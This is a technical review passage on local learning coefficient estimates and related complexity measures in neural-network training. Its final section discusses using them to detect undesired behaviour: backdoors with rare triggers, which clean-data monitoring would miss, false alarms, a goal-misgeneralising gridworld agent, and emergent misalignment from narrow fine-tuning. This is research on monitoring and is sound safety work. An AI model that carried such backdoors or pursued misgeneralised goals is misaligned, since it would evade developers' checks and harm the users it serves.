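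The LLC's greater weakness is that it can change when a network gains no new ability. It fell after the grokking networks had stopped improving, and weights that shrink to zero can lower it without changing the function. LLC estimates also vary with training settings. In Lau and colleagues' experiments with the image classifier ResNet18, networks trained with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum (the share of each update that carries over into the next) had lower LLC estimates, even when the training loss was near zero in all cases.

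The result shows that training settings affect the LLC in ways that don't show up in the training loss. It doesn't prove that the LLC can change while the function stays the same, because two networks with near-zero training loss can still classify new images differently. The experiment also compares separate networks instead of checkpoints from one run.

Developers often lower the learning rate during training. If a lower learning rate leads to solutions with a higher local learning coefficient (LLC), the LLC estimate could rise when the rate drops, whether or not the network has learned anything new. Cullen and colleagues found a related pattern in grokking, where networks trained with higher learning rates had lower LLC peaks. A study that tracks complexity should therefore plot the learning rate alongside the LLC, and ideally repeat the run with the learning rate change at a different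 step.

### Finding the part that changed

An LLC for the whole network can't show which component changed. Refined LLCs are meant to narrow this down. For a weight-refined LLC, the sampler changes only one component, such as an attention head. A data-refined LLC uses the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code.

The product model f(x) = θ₁θ₂x shows what weight refinement can add. The refined LLC of θ₁ comes from varying θ₁ alone:

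| Parameters | Function | LLC of the whole model | Refined LLC of θ₁ | Refined LLC of θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| (2, 3) | 6x | ½ | ½ | ½ |

If the model starts at (0, 0) and learns the function 6x by moving to (2, 3), its ordinary LLC doesn't change, but both refined LLCs rise from 0 to ½. Refinement makes the measure more sensitive here but also less specific. The refined LLC of θ₁ also rises when the model moves from (0, 0) to (0, 3), even though the function stays the same. The refined values don't add up to the LLC of the whole model, so they can't show each component's share of the total complexity.

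Hoogland and colleagues cite follow-up work that applied both kinds of refinement to a two-layer language model like theirs and computed a separate curve for each attention head. During training, the curves separated into groups that matched the heads' roles, such as attending to the previous token or continuing repeated sequences. Data refinement then helped show which kinds of text the heads specialised in.

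This is the best evidence on attribution in small networks, because the curves identified particular heads that the researchers could examine with other methods. The curves also led to the discovery of a circuit for predicting multigrams, which are common combinations of tokens that need not be adjacent. A measure is more useful if it leads researchers to a mechanism they weren't looking for than if it only matches one they already know.

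Even so, two heads can have similar curves for different reasons, and a head's curve can change because another part of the network has changed. In the product model, θ₁ has a refined LLC of 0 at (0, 0) and ½ at (0, 3), although θ₁ = 0 at both points. Data refinement can also bias the estimate, because a checkpoint near a minimum of its training loss may be on a steep slope of the loss on code alone.

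### Which came first, the boundaries or the abilities?

Hoogland and colleagues took their stage boundaries from the LLC curve and then searched for changes that matched them. This is better than choosing the boundaries to fit known abilities, but it still involves judgement. They acknowledge that the boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the choice between ordinary and logarithmic time, and how small a slope counts as a plateau. Once these are fixed, a program can find the boundaries automatically.

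Some boundaries depend on these choices more than others. At steps 6,500 and 8,500 in the language model, the LLC changes direction, so its slope passes through zero in both ordinary and logarithmic time. At steps 900 and 17,000, the LLC only slows down between two periods of growth, and whether such a slowdown counts as a boundary depends on the threshold. In the regression network, the LLC changes direction at steps 40,000 and 320,000 and slows down at steps 1,000 and 126,000.

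Researchers can also find matches by chance if they check many measures. Suppose they examine ten independent measures, each with a 20% chance of changing noticeably in any given stage. They would find at least one match in about 89% of stages, even if the LLC had nothing to do with learning. Hoogland and colleagues' matches are more convincing than this because several follow a sensible order, from token pairs to longer sequences to induction. But the researchers chose a two-layer attention-only model because earlier work had shown that such models form induction heads, so they already knew one of the main abilities to look for.

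In the other experiments, the researchers knew even more in advance. Carroll and colleagues had formulas for both solutions before they trained their networks. They dated the turn away from ridge regression to the step with the lowest loss on new rules, a measure of behaviour. Cullen and colleagues chose modular addition because it was known to produce grokking. These experiments are good tests of whether complexity changes during a known transition, but they can't show how often the LLC would give a false positive during ordinary training.

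The timing of the matches is also approximate. In the language model, the pairs of heads that would later perform induction began to interact near the start of LM2, at around step 900. The induction heads' attention pattern didn't develop until LM4, which began at step 8,500. The LLC boundary at step 8,500 therefore matches the development of the attention pattern but comes thousands of steps after the first signs of the mechanism. In the regression network, the clearest deterioration on large inputs came between steps 75,000 and 130,000, but most of the fall in the LLC came after step 126,000.

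As calculated, none of these boundaries could have served as a warning. A plateau or peak can be identified only from later points on the curve, and the smoothing uses later checkpoints to estimate the slope at earlier ones. In grokking, the LLC peaks before accuracy on unseen pairs rises, so a detector that used only past checkpoints might give some warning. Researchers would have to choose its threshold on one set of runs and test it on another, including runs that never generalise.

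The same approach would work for the transformer stages. One team could settle on a procedure for calculating the boundaries, apply it to new training runs and record the results before anyone measured the networks' abilities. A second team could date the changes in behaviour and structure without seeing the LLC curves. The teams could then compare how many boundaries match these changes with how many would match if the boundaries were placed at random.

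## Does the learning coefficient say more than curvature in a pretrained language model?

Testing whether complexity tracks learning is harder in a pretrained language model than in a small transformer, because researchers rarely know when a given mechanism formed. Ji and colleagues could test this across Pythia-1B's 154 checkpoints because they had already identified the model's bracket-matching mechanism through interventions. They found that curvature accounts for almost all of an LLC estimate, as long as the sampler stays where the model's predictions are nearly unchanged. However, different summaries of that curvature track different things.

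### A bracket-matching circuit

The inputs are strings of correctly nested brackets, such as ( [ ] ), with four types of bracket and up to 16 levels of nesting. Whenever the next token is a closing bracket, the model has to predict its type. A stack solves this task by adding each opening bracket to the top of a pile and removing the top one at each closing bracket. The correct closing bracket always matches the opening bracket on top. Researchers can calculate the correct stack at every position and look for it inside the network.

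Pythia-1B learns the task gradually and incompletely. The final model's top prediction is correct at 59.5% of scored positions. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually also legal at those positions. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

The model has 144 components: 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, which process each position separately. To find the circuit, Ji and colleagues set each component's output to zero in turn, then restored components to a disabled model until it recovered 80% of its original preference for the correct bracket over an incorrect one. Using these results along with patching, probes and attention patterns, they identified 26 components that encode the current token, update the stack, read the type of bracket to close, convert it to a closing bracket and adjust the final prediction.

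In a test of the circuit on new strings, removing the directions that represent the stack from the components that update it cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%, so the model uses these particular directions.

Ji and colleagues followed three attention heads in layer 7 on a version of the task with two types of bracket. One head contributed most at step 1,000, another at step 3,000 and the third at the end of training. A component's causal effect can therefore change because an existing function has moved between components, even if the model has learned no new function.

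### Four measures of a component's geometry

Ji and colleagues measured a component's geometry by altering only its weights and calculating K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered predictions. K is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum of K, which removes the bias that arises when a checkpoint lies on a slope of the loss. But K measures how much altering the weights changes the predictions, whether or not those predictions are correct.

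Let r be the typical size of the alteration, relative to the typical weight in the same matrix. Averaged over random directions,

average K = r²A + r⁴B + smaller terms

A is the *Fisher trace*, which Ji and colleagues define as half the sum of the eigenvalues μᵢ of the component's Fisher matrix. B is the *quartic coefficient*, which is positive when K rises faster than a parabola. For K = u²/2 + u⁴, A is 1/2 and B is 3, so at r = 0.1 the quartic term adds 6% to the quadratic one.

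If K is exactly quadratic, the LLC estimate is again half of MacKay's count:

q = ½ Σ sμᵢ/(1 + sμᵢ), with s = τr²

Here τ and 1/r² correspond to nβ and γ. When s is small, q is approximately sA, which is the Fisher trace in different units. When s is large, every direction with curvature well above 1/s contributes about ½, however steep it is. Ji and colleagues call this the *large-temperature count* and use s = 1,000,000.

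Two components can have the same trace but very different counts. One with a single direction of curvature 1 and one with 100 directions of curvature 0.01 both have a trace of 0.5, but their counts are 0.5 and 50.

The last measure, the *gain Fisher*, is based on the component's output instead of its individual weights. It is the second derivative of K with respect to g, at g = 0, when the output is multiplied by 1 + g. It measures how much the predictions change when the output becomes slightly stronger or weaker.

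An attention head in Pythia-1B has about 2 million parameters and an MLP about 34 million, so their Fisher matrices are too large to write out. Ji and colleagues estimated sums over the eigenvalues by multiplying each matrix by random vectors. They did this for all 22,176 combinations of component and checkpoint.

### How much of the estimate lies beyond curvature?

In theory, the learning coefficient can contain information that curvature misses, as it does for the loss w⁴. Ji and colleagues calculated how much the quartic part of K changed the LLC estimate for 33 components of Pythia-1B at 28 checkpoints. At s = 10,000, the quartic contribution was typically 0.032% of the estimate, and it was below 0.33% in 90% of cases. For practical purposes, the estimate was a function of the Fisher eigenvalues.

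This result applies to the estimate and may not hold for the exact LLC. Each tenfold increase in s between 10,000 and 1,000,000 raised the count about fourfold. If the eigenvalues were clearly split between large values and zeros, the count would have levelled off at half the number of curved directions as s increased. The count therefore depends on the chosen s, and we can't tell whether the directions it omits are slightly curved, quartic or completely flat.

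The loss looks less like a parabola further from the checkpoint. When the weights were altered by 40% of their typical size, the estimate for the MLP in layer 0 was 13% below the quadratic prediction at the start of training, 34% above it at step 2,000 and 3% above it at the end. The peak came while the circuit was forming, but several of these sampling runs failed their convergence checks, and the MLP samples left the region where predictions are preserved. The quartic coefficient followed a similar course in most components, so it doesn't identify the ones that match brackets.

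### Do geometry and causal effect change together?

Ji and colleagues measured each component's causal effect as the divergence in predictions after setting its output to zero. They then correlated changes in this effect between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in the geometry. These are rank correlations, adjusted for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. For the measures other than the trace, they also adjusted for the trace. The table gives medians over components:

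| Measure | All 144 components | 26 circuit components | 118 other components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Large-temperature count | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Quartic coefficient | −0.07 | 0.02 | −0.09 |

The Fisher trace correlated positively with causal effect in 97% of components, and the correlation was 0.55 when the researchers repeated the measurement on new strings for 33 of them. But the correlation mostly reflects a trend across the whole model, because it was still 0.50 when they replaced each component's own causal effect with the median effect across all components. A rise in one component's trace is therefore weak evidence that the component itself has become more important.

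The count is more specific, since it had a correlation of 0.40 with the component's own effect but only 0.13 with the median effect. The 0.40 correlation remains after adjusting for the trace, so the count adds information beyond the trace, although both come from the same curvature.

The gain Fisher's near-perfect correlation with the causal effect is less impressive than it looks, because both measure what happens when g changes. The causal effect is measured by setting g to −1, which removes the component's output, and the gain Fisher measures the effect of a very small change in g. This makes it a useful substitute for removing components one by one, but it doesn't show that the geometry of the weights can reveal their function.

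These correlations also can't show how well any measure detects a complexity jump. Only 13 of the 154 checkpoints come from the first 2,000 steps, so the results mostly describe gradual changes later in training. The study didn't test whether a sudden change in geometry marks when a component first joins the circuit.

### What moves the Fisher trace?

A component's Fisher trace can change even if its own weights don't, because the trace also depends on the component's inputs and on how later layers use its output. Ji and colleagues separated these influences by combining weights from neighbouring checkpoints, for example one component from the later checkpoint and everything else from the earlier one. On average, later parts of the network accounted for 44% of the change in the trace, earlier parts for 35% and the component itself for 21%. Late in training, most components' traces rose because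 their inputs changed, while changes in their own weights typically lowered them.

The direction of the trend can also depend on the units. Ji and colleagues normally measured alterations relative to the size of the weights at the end of training. In these units, the trace of the MLP in layer 2 fell from 2.80 to 0.51 over training. Relative to the size of the weights at each checkpoint, it rose from 0.13 to 0.51. Both calculations are correct, and the trends differ because the weights grew during training. Such a rescaling wouldn't change the exact LLC, but it does change estimates that are mostly Fisher trace.

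Training settings can also change curvature. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) found that the region of low loss around a language model gradually widened during pretraining, and that smaller batches made it wider. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) studied sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, in OLMo-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Sharpness tended to rise until it approached the highest value at which training was stable for the given learning rate. A change in learning rate could therefore change the curvature even if the model learned nothing new.

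Sharpness can increase even as the loss basin gets wider on average. If the largest eigenvalue rises from 10 to 20 while a thousand others fall from 0.1 to 0.05, sharpness doubles but the sum falls from 110 to 70. A claim that "curvature increased" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure the researchers used.

### Why a circuit can grow stronger without using more directions

The count hardly followed causal effect in the bracket circuit, although it did in other components. Ji and colleagues give a simple example of how this can happen. Suppose a model's output has variance 1 and mean sθ, where s is now a fixed strength, and the trained value of θ is 1. The divergence from the trained model is

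K = ½s²(θ − 1)²

Setting θ to zero has an effect of s²/2, so if s grows from 1 to 3, the effect rises from 0.5 to 4.5. The Fisher trace also rises. But the data constrain only one direction in both cases, so λ remains 1/2 and the large-temperature count stays at almost exactly 0.5.

Ji and colleagues conclude that the bracket circuit grew mostly by strengthening its outputs along directions that were already constrained. The correlations of 0.56 for the trace and 0.09 for the count fit this explanation, but the trace's correlation is largely a model-wide trend, so it only modestly supports a claim about these particular components. The gain Fisher is better evidence because it follows each component's own output.

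The count's insensitivity to strength could be an advantage for tracking new functions. A circuit that performs the same computation more strongly hasn't acquired a new function, so the count should stay constant. But the count should rise when the circuit first forms, and a single correlation over all of training can't separate the circuit's formation from its later strengthening.

### Components that duplicate one another

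Measuring components separately can miss functions that several of them share. At step 32,000, removing all eight attention heads in layer 0 reduced the model's preference for the right bracket by 2.80. Removing them one at a time reduced it by a total of only 0.08, because the remaining heads could compensate. During training, changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated with the sum of their individual effects on predictions (0.71), but not with the effect of removing them together (0.03).

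In a pretrained language model, the learning coefficient could in principle provide more information than curvature. For example, take a model with output a + b − ab, trained to a = b = 1. Setting either parameter to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. With u = a − 1 and v = b − 1, the squared error is u²v², which has the same form as the loss in the product model with a true slope of zero. The joint LLC is therefore 1/2, although the Hessian and both refined LLCs are zero.

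The measurements in Pythia-1B showed nothing this clear. At the final checkpoint, the joint estimate for the eight heads was 3.90, while the separate estimates summed to 4.14. Curvature alone can explain this gap, because a direction that two heads share counts twice when we measure the heads separately.

Ji and colleagues also tested pairs of components using a measure that goes beyond the Fisher matrix. It measures how much changing both components' outputs together alters the predictions in a way that neither change could alone. Over training, its median correlation with the interaction between the two components' causal effects was 0.14 to 0.16 for pairs in the circuit on three new batches of strings, and about 0.05 for other pairs. The relationship is weak, but it is the study's best evidence that geometry beyond curvature reflects the mechanism.

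### Ranking components on brackets and natural text

At the final checkpoint, the researchers also tested whether the components with the highest LLC estimates had the largest causal effects. They used an accept-or-reject sampler that stayed close to the checkpoint, and all the runs in this comparison passed their convergence checks. On the synthetic brackets, the rank correlation between LLC estimates and causal effects was 0.64 overall, 0.51 among attention heads and 0.80 among MLPs. But the LLC estimates ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a correlation of 0.997, so this measure of curvature predicted the causal ranking about as well.

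On brackets in natural text, the correlation with causal effect fell to 0.16 overall and was −0.18 among attention heads. The natural sample was small (177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic sample), and Ji and colleagues had identified the circuit only on synthetic strings. Still, the low correlation is a reason not to assume that a result on an artificial task will carry over to ordinary text.

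The scaling of the noise affected the correlations about as much as the choice of text did. When the sampler's prior used noise of the same absolute size for every weight, instead of noise relative to each matrix's typical weight, the correlations rose to 0.86 on synthetic brackets and 0.56 on natural text. Neither scaling is obviously right, and picking the one that gives the higher correlation would overstate the agreement.

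### A variable that only the nonlocal estimate followed

One result seems to favour the ordinary SGLD estimate over the more careful local measurements. Ji and colleagues trained a probe to read the distance back to the most recent unclosed bracket, which is useful for matching brackets, from the model's activity in layer 2. The probe explained 23% of the variation in this distance at the start of training, 64% at step 2,000 and 59% at the end. After adjusting for loss, weight size and training step, the SGLD estimates followed this curve with a median correlation of 0.46, and no local measure followed it nearly as well.

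The SGLD chains had left the region where the model's predictions are preserved, so this estimate reflects how the model breaks under large changes to its weights. It might still be useful for monitoring, even though it isn't a valid LLC. But its changes between neighbouring checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.02 with the probe's, so it gives almost no help in dating when the model learned the variable.

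The correlation also doesn't identify where in the model the learning happened. The median covers all 144 components, and 117 of them come after layer 2, so they cannot affect the activations probed there. Their estimates must reflect something that changed across the whole model. Weight growth explains part of the correlation, which fell from 0.61 to 0.46 when adjusted for weight size. On the version with two types of bracket, the adjusted correlation was only 0.24.

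### Compressibility

We can also measure a model's complexity by how much we can compress it before its predictions get worse. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects this idea to the learning coefficient through the minimum description length principle, under which a better model is one that allows a shorter description of the data.

A sender can transmit a dataset by first describing a model and then encoding the data with it. A more precise description of the model takes more bits but makes the encoded data shorter. The ideal code uses the true distribution, which the receiver would have to know already. Urdshals and colleagues proved that there is a two-part code whose total length exceeds the ideal code's by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, the same penalty as in the free energy, plus a bounded term. A solution with a lower λ occupies more of the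 parameter space, so the sender can describe it less precisely. The proof assumes independent examples and a model that can represent the true distribution exactly.

To measure compressibility in practice, they rounded each weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5 nats. An informal argument links this to the LLC: with d parameters and a loss tolerance of ε, each weight should need about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits.

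They tested this on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. For much of this period, compressibility in bits was linearly related to the LLC estimate (R² of at least 0.98), and models with higher estimates were harder to compress. Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones gave a similar but less regular pattern, and in the largest model this measure stopped rising late in training.

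The close fit is weaker evidence than it seems. Except in the smallest models, the LLC estimates rose smoothly throughout training. The models also became steadily harder to compress, so Urdshals and colleagues got similar curves when they plotted compressibility against the training step. Two smooth, rising curves can fit each other well even if neither tracks the learning of particular functions. In Pythia-1B, most of the improvement on the bracket-distance probe had already happened by step 2,000, where these measurements begin.

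The size of the estimates is also a problem. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that values in the hundreds are unrealistically low for models with up to billions of parameters. If the estimate for the largest model rose by 100, their formula would predict an increase of about 0.00000001 bits per weight at the tolerance they used. Rounding experiments couldn't detect a change that small, so the leading term of the formula can't explain the observed relationship unless the true LLC is far larger than the estimate.

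Their sampler settings suggest another explanation. They used nβ = 30, so an estimate of 100 means that the average loss rose by 3.3 nats per token during sampling. That rise is far above the 0.5 nats allowed in the compression test and the 0.1 nats in Ji and colleagues' region. If sampling brought every checkpoint to a similar loss, the LLC estimates would mostly be the loss curve turned upside down, as they were for the full model in Ji and colleagues' SGLD measurements. Comparing compressibility directly with the loss would test this.

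One LLC estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU. At that rate, measuring 154 checkpoints once would take about 540 GPU-hours, and repeating estimates to check the settings would add to that. The rounding test only requires repeated evaluations of the loss, without a sampler, so it may be more practical to track through training.

### Local volume

The learning coefficient describes how fast a volume shrinks, but researchers can also try to estimate the volume itself. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) defined a network's local volume as the probability that randomly initialised parameters would land in a region around it. The region extends along each straight line from the trained network until the predictions diverge from the trained network's by more than a set amount, usually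 0.01 nats. A smaller volume means specifying the network takes more information.

They chose random directions, searched along each one for the distance r at which the divergence reached the cutoff, and combined the results. Without the correction for the initial distribution, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ, where n is the number of parameters. This average is correct in principle, but rare directions with very large r dominate it, and a small sample almost always misses them.

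For example, suppose the region is an ellipsoid that extends a distance of 1 along half its axes and 100 along the other half. A random direction usually reaches the edge at a distance of about 1.4, because even a small component along the short axes is enough to leave the region. But a sphere of the same volume would have a radius of 10. With 1,000 parameters, a typical estimate of the volume is therefore too small by about 850 orders of magnitude.

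Scherlis and Belrose reduced the error by sampling flatter directions more often, using gradient statistics that the Adam optimiser already collects. This gave larger and therefore probably more accurate volumes, but they don't know how much error remains. For the final Pythia-31M model, they estimated a probability of one in 10^360,000,000. This corresponds to about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits commonly used to store one. The estimated volume may be too small, or the trained weights may be very unlikely under the initial distribution.

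During Pythia-31M's training, the estimated volume fell rapidly at first, then smoothly at a roughly exponential rate. This fits the idea that the model accumulates information, but the study didn't compare the curve with the formation of any known mechanism.

Scherlis and Belrose got a more informative result by comparing two image classifiers, one trained normally and the other trained to fit its training images while doing badly on a separate set. The second network, which generalised worse, had the larger local volume for much of training. Its volume fell below the normal network's at around step 30,000, when its losses on the two kinds of unseen image also diverged strongly. By the end of training, the difference in volume was visible even on training images that both networks handled equally well. Local volume can therefore reflect a difference that performance on those images doesn't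 show, although earlier in training it would have ranked the two networks the other way round.

They also varied the cutoff for Pythia-31M and found that the volume shrank with an exponent of about n/2, as in a regular model. They suggest that the divergence may be less degenerate than the training loss, or that the initial distribution limits the effect of flat directions.

The sampling method could also produce this exponent. If the divergence is quadratic along a random direction, the distance to the cutoff ε is proportional to √ε, so rⁿ is proportional to ε^(n/2). This is true even if most axes are completely flat, because a random direction almost always has some component along a curved one. The result is therefore not good evidence that Pythia-31M lacks degeneracy, and this method can't replace an LLC estimate.

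The main advantage of the fast volume estimate is that it takes less computation than sampling. Scherlis and Belrose typically used 100 random directions per checkpoint and evaluated Pythia-31M on only 20 text sequences, without having to run a sampler until it settled. They suggest that a slower SGLD calculation, which combines samples from a series of temperatures, could give a more accurate volume for checking the fast estimates.

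## Can complexity measures show that a network is acquiring undesired behaviour?

A jump in complexity doesn't show whether the new function is desired. If the LLC estimate rises by 20 between two checkpoints, the network may have learned to find security flaws in code or to insert them. An undesired solution may also be simpler than the desired one, so watching for increases isn't enough. A network may also use an undesired function so rarely that it hardly affects the average loss.

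### Rare triggers

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a network misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Suppose the trigger appears in one training example in 10,000, and learning the backdoor lowers the loss on those examples by 5 nats. The average loss then falls by 0.0005 nats, which is too small to notice on a loss curve.

In principle the LLC could reveal the backdoor anyway, because the strength of the curvature doesn't affect the exact LLC. If the backdoor makes one previously flat direction curve, λ rises by ½, however rare the trigger is, as long as it appears in the data at all. Estimates are less sensitive. Suppose the direction has a curvature of 10 on triggered examples and is flat on all others, so its average curvature over the training data is 0.001. With a quadratic loss and nβ = 1,000, a perfect sampler would give:

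| Data used for the estimate | Average curvature | Contribution at γ = 1 | Contribution at γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No triggered examples | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One triggered example in 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.250 | 0.005 |
| Only triggered examples | 10 | 0.500 | 0.495 |

The last row is a data-refined LLC, which recovers nearly the whole contribution, but only someone who already has triggered examples can compute it. A developer who estimates the LLC on clean data, as in the first row, would not see the contribution.

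A developer who doesn't know the trigger could still guess at suspicious kinds of input, such as requests for dangerous information, and compute a separate LLC curve for each. Refined LLCs have already helped researchers find out what individual attention heads do in small networks. However, the developer could also test the network's behaviour on these inputs directly. A refined LLC is only worth the extra computation if it changes before the behaviour does, or while the behaviour on those inputs stays the same.

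### False alarms

A detector that monitors a whole training run has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it has a 5% chance of raising an alarm at any checkpoint where nothing has changed. Over 100 such checkpoints, it will raise about five false alarms, and if the errors are independent, the chance of a run with none is only 0.6%. A developer who monitored all 144 components of Pythia-1B separately would get about 720 false alarms over the same checkpoints.

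A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more real changes. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the run near 5%, the rate at each checkpoint has to be about 0.05%. For normally distributed errors, this raises the threshold from 1.96 standard deviations to 3.48. In Hoogland and colleagues' regression network, the change between two LLC estimates had a standard deviation of about 5.9, so the smallest detectable change would rise from about 12 to about 21, and the fall of 12.3 in the network's third stage would be too small to detect.

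Most of the correct alarms would also be about harmless changes. Suppose a network learns ten wanted functions and one unwanted function during the run, and the detector detects all eleven. Adding the four or five false alarms from the other checkpoints gives about 15 alarms, only one of which would be about the unwanted function.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the cost of checking. Barez and colleagues describe research on predicting whether a language model will memorise a particular piece of training text. In that setting, a missed case means training a full model that leaks the text, while a false alarm only means discarding a cheap trial run, so accepting many false alarms makes sense. Pausing a large training run for five false alarms would be much harder to justify.

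### A change of policy without a change in performance

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* includes a small test of whether the LLC can reveal a change that performance doesn't. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, and its regret is how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible. The study estimates the LLC using regret in place of loss.

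The agent is a mouse on an 11-by-11 grid, and it gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The reward shrinks with every step, so shorter paths are better. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of training episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The researchers trained 25 networks, which typically went through three policies:

| Policy | Average LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
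|---|---|---|
| Move up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| Head for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Take a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

At each change of policy, regret fell quickly and the LLC estimate rose quickly. As with loss, a fall in the checkpoint's own regret can raise the estimate by itself. The researchers therefore tested whether the estimates were just a linear function of regret, and rejected this using data from 23 runs (p ≈ 0.0001). Falling regret could still account for much of the rise.

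The corner policy is undesired if the designer wants a mouse that looks for cheese. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one during much of its training. The corner policy is also simpler, with an LLC estimate less than half that of the cheese-seeking policy.

The free-energy formula implies that a Bayesian posterior would give the corner policy more weight until the agent has seen enough episodes. If the estimates are accurate, the two policies differ in λ by about 203. With a regret difference of 0.01, the other policy gains more weight after about 250,000 episodes. If the situations that separate the policies are half as common, the regret difference is 0.005 and the switch comes at about 530,000. The rarer these situations are, the longer a simple undesired policy keeps its advantage, at least for a Bayesian learner.

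An alarm based on a rising LLC would have gone off twice in a typical run, once when the mouse started heading for the corner and once when it started looking for the cheese. The jumps alone don't show which of the two policies was undesired.

The researchers then estimated the LLC using only states with the cheese in the top-left corner, where both the corner policy and the cheese-seeking policy are optimal. The change from one policy to the other still often showed up as a spike in the estimate or a sudden change in its slope. This is the most encouraging result for safety monitoring. The policies differed only in situations that the estimate left out, so a developer might not always need to know where the undesired behaviour would appear.

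This result is still preliminary. The estimates varied much more, both within and between networks, than those on the training distribution. The study doesn't report how often the change was visible, or how often similar spikes appeared when the policy stayed the same. The researchers also knew when each change happened, because they could measure the policy in every state.

Specificity is a problem in the main experiment too. In every run, the LLC estimate gradually fell during the cheese-seeking phase, although the policy and regret barely changed. The researchers attribute this to the network finding simpler ways to represent the same policy.

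### Choosing between two algorithms

If λ helps determine which solution training finds, then changing λ should change the outcome. Wang and Murfet (2026) tested this in *Patterning* by altering the training data. They chose the alterations using susceptibilities, the rates at which an average over the posterior, such as an LLC estimate, changes as the data shift slightly towards a chosen example.

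The task was to classify strings of round brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data fit two rules. The Nested rule accepts only correctly nested strings, while the Equal-Count rule accepts any string with as many opening brackets as closing ones. The rules give different answers for strings such as ))((, which the training data didn't include. Accuracy on these strings therefore shows which rule a network has learned, since it is near 1 for Nested and near 0 for Equal-Count.

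Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the posterior should favour the one with the lower λ. Ignoring smaller terms, if one solution's λ is lower by 1, the posterior odds in its favour are n to one, where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, that is 10,000 to one. But when networks were actually trained on the original data, most learned Equal-Count and some learned Nested. This could be because the two λs are very close, or because the random starting point matters more in training than it does for a posterior.

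Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks and looked for strings that should raise the LLC of one rule more than that of the other. This led them to two kinds of string. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings also have two brackets too many of one type, but close brackets before opening them for much of their length. Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them to the data didn't reveal which rule was intended. For each version of the data, Wang and Murfet compared the LLCs of 15 existing networks and trained 100 new ones:

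| Strings added | LLC of Nested networks | LLC of Equal-Count networks | Average accuracy where the rules disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.310 |
| Almost nested | Rose substantially | Hardly changed | 0.004 |
| Almost equal | Fell a lot | Fell a little | 0.497 |

As planned, the almost-nested strings raised the LLC of Nested networks, and all 100 new networks learned Equal-Count. But Nested is the correct rule, so the clearest success in this experiment was removing the desired algorithm.

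Steering towards Nested worked less well. Wang and Murfet intended the almost-equal strings to raise the LLC of Equal-Count, but the LLC fell for both rules. It fell further for Nested, which still shifted the balance towards Nested, and more networks learned it, but many didn't. Wang and Murfet suggest that their linear approximation may break down for changes to the data this large.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between two curves, because the researchers changed the data and predicted the direction of the result. However, adding almost-nested strings changes more than the LLC. It also raises the loss early in training for a network that has only roughly learned to check nesting, and that alone might push networks towards Equal-Count. A useful control would be a dataset that is equally hard for partly trained networks but leaves the LLCs of the finished solutions unchanged.

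The method also needs examples of both solutions. A developer who already has a network with the undesired algorithm could use the method to design better training data, but it doesn't help with an algorithm that nobody has seen yet.

Wang and Murfet got a cleaner result with induction heads, in the same two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely linked to induction, then changed those tokens' weight in the training loss. Leaving the tokens out of the loss almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, while giving them four times the weight made the heads form sooner. This isn't surprising, since the tokens often came from repeated phrases, but it shows that the susceptibilities picked out the right data.

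### Emergent misalignment

The experiments with mice and brackets used small networks with known solutions. Emergent misalignment is a more realistic test. It happens when developers fine-tune a language model on data that are harmful in one narrow way. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. A model fine-tuned on insecure code or bad medical advice, for example, may give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

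The undesired solution may also be easier in emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow task alone, but that the broadly misaligned solution is more stable and more efficient. This resembles the simplicity argument for the corner policy, although stability and efficiency are not the same as a low λ.

*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarises two 2025 studies that reported sharp transitions during this kind of fine-tuning. Turner and colleagues found that models learned the parameter directions responsible for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. Arnold and Lörch found that the size of the loss gradient peaked well before the behaviour changed, which would make the peak an early warning.

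In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for these signals in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a language model with 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Like Turner and colleagues, they used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. In the smallest version, each added matrix is the product of two vectors.

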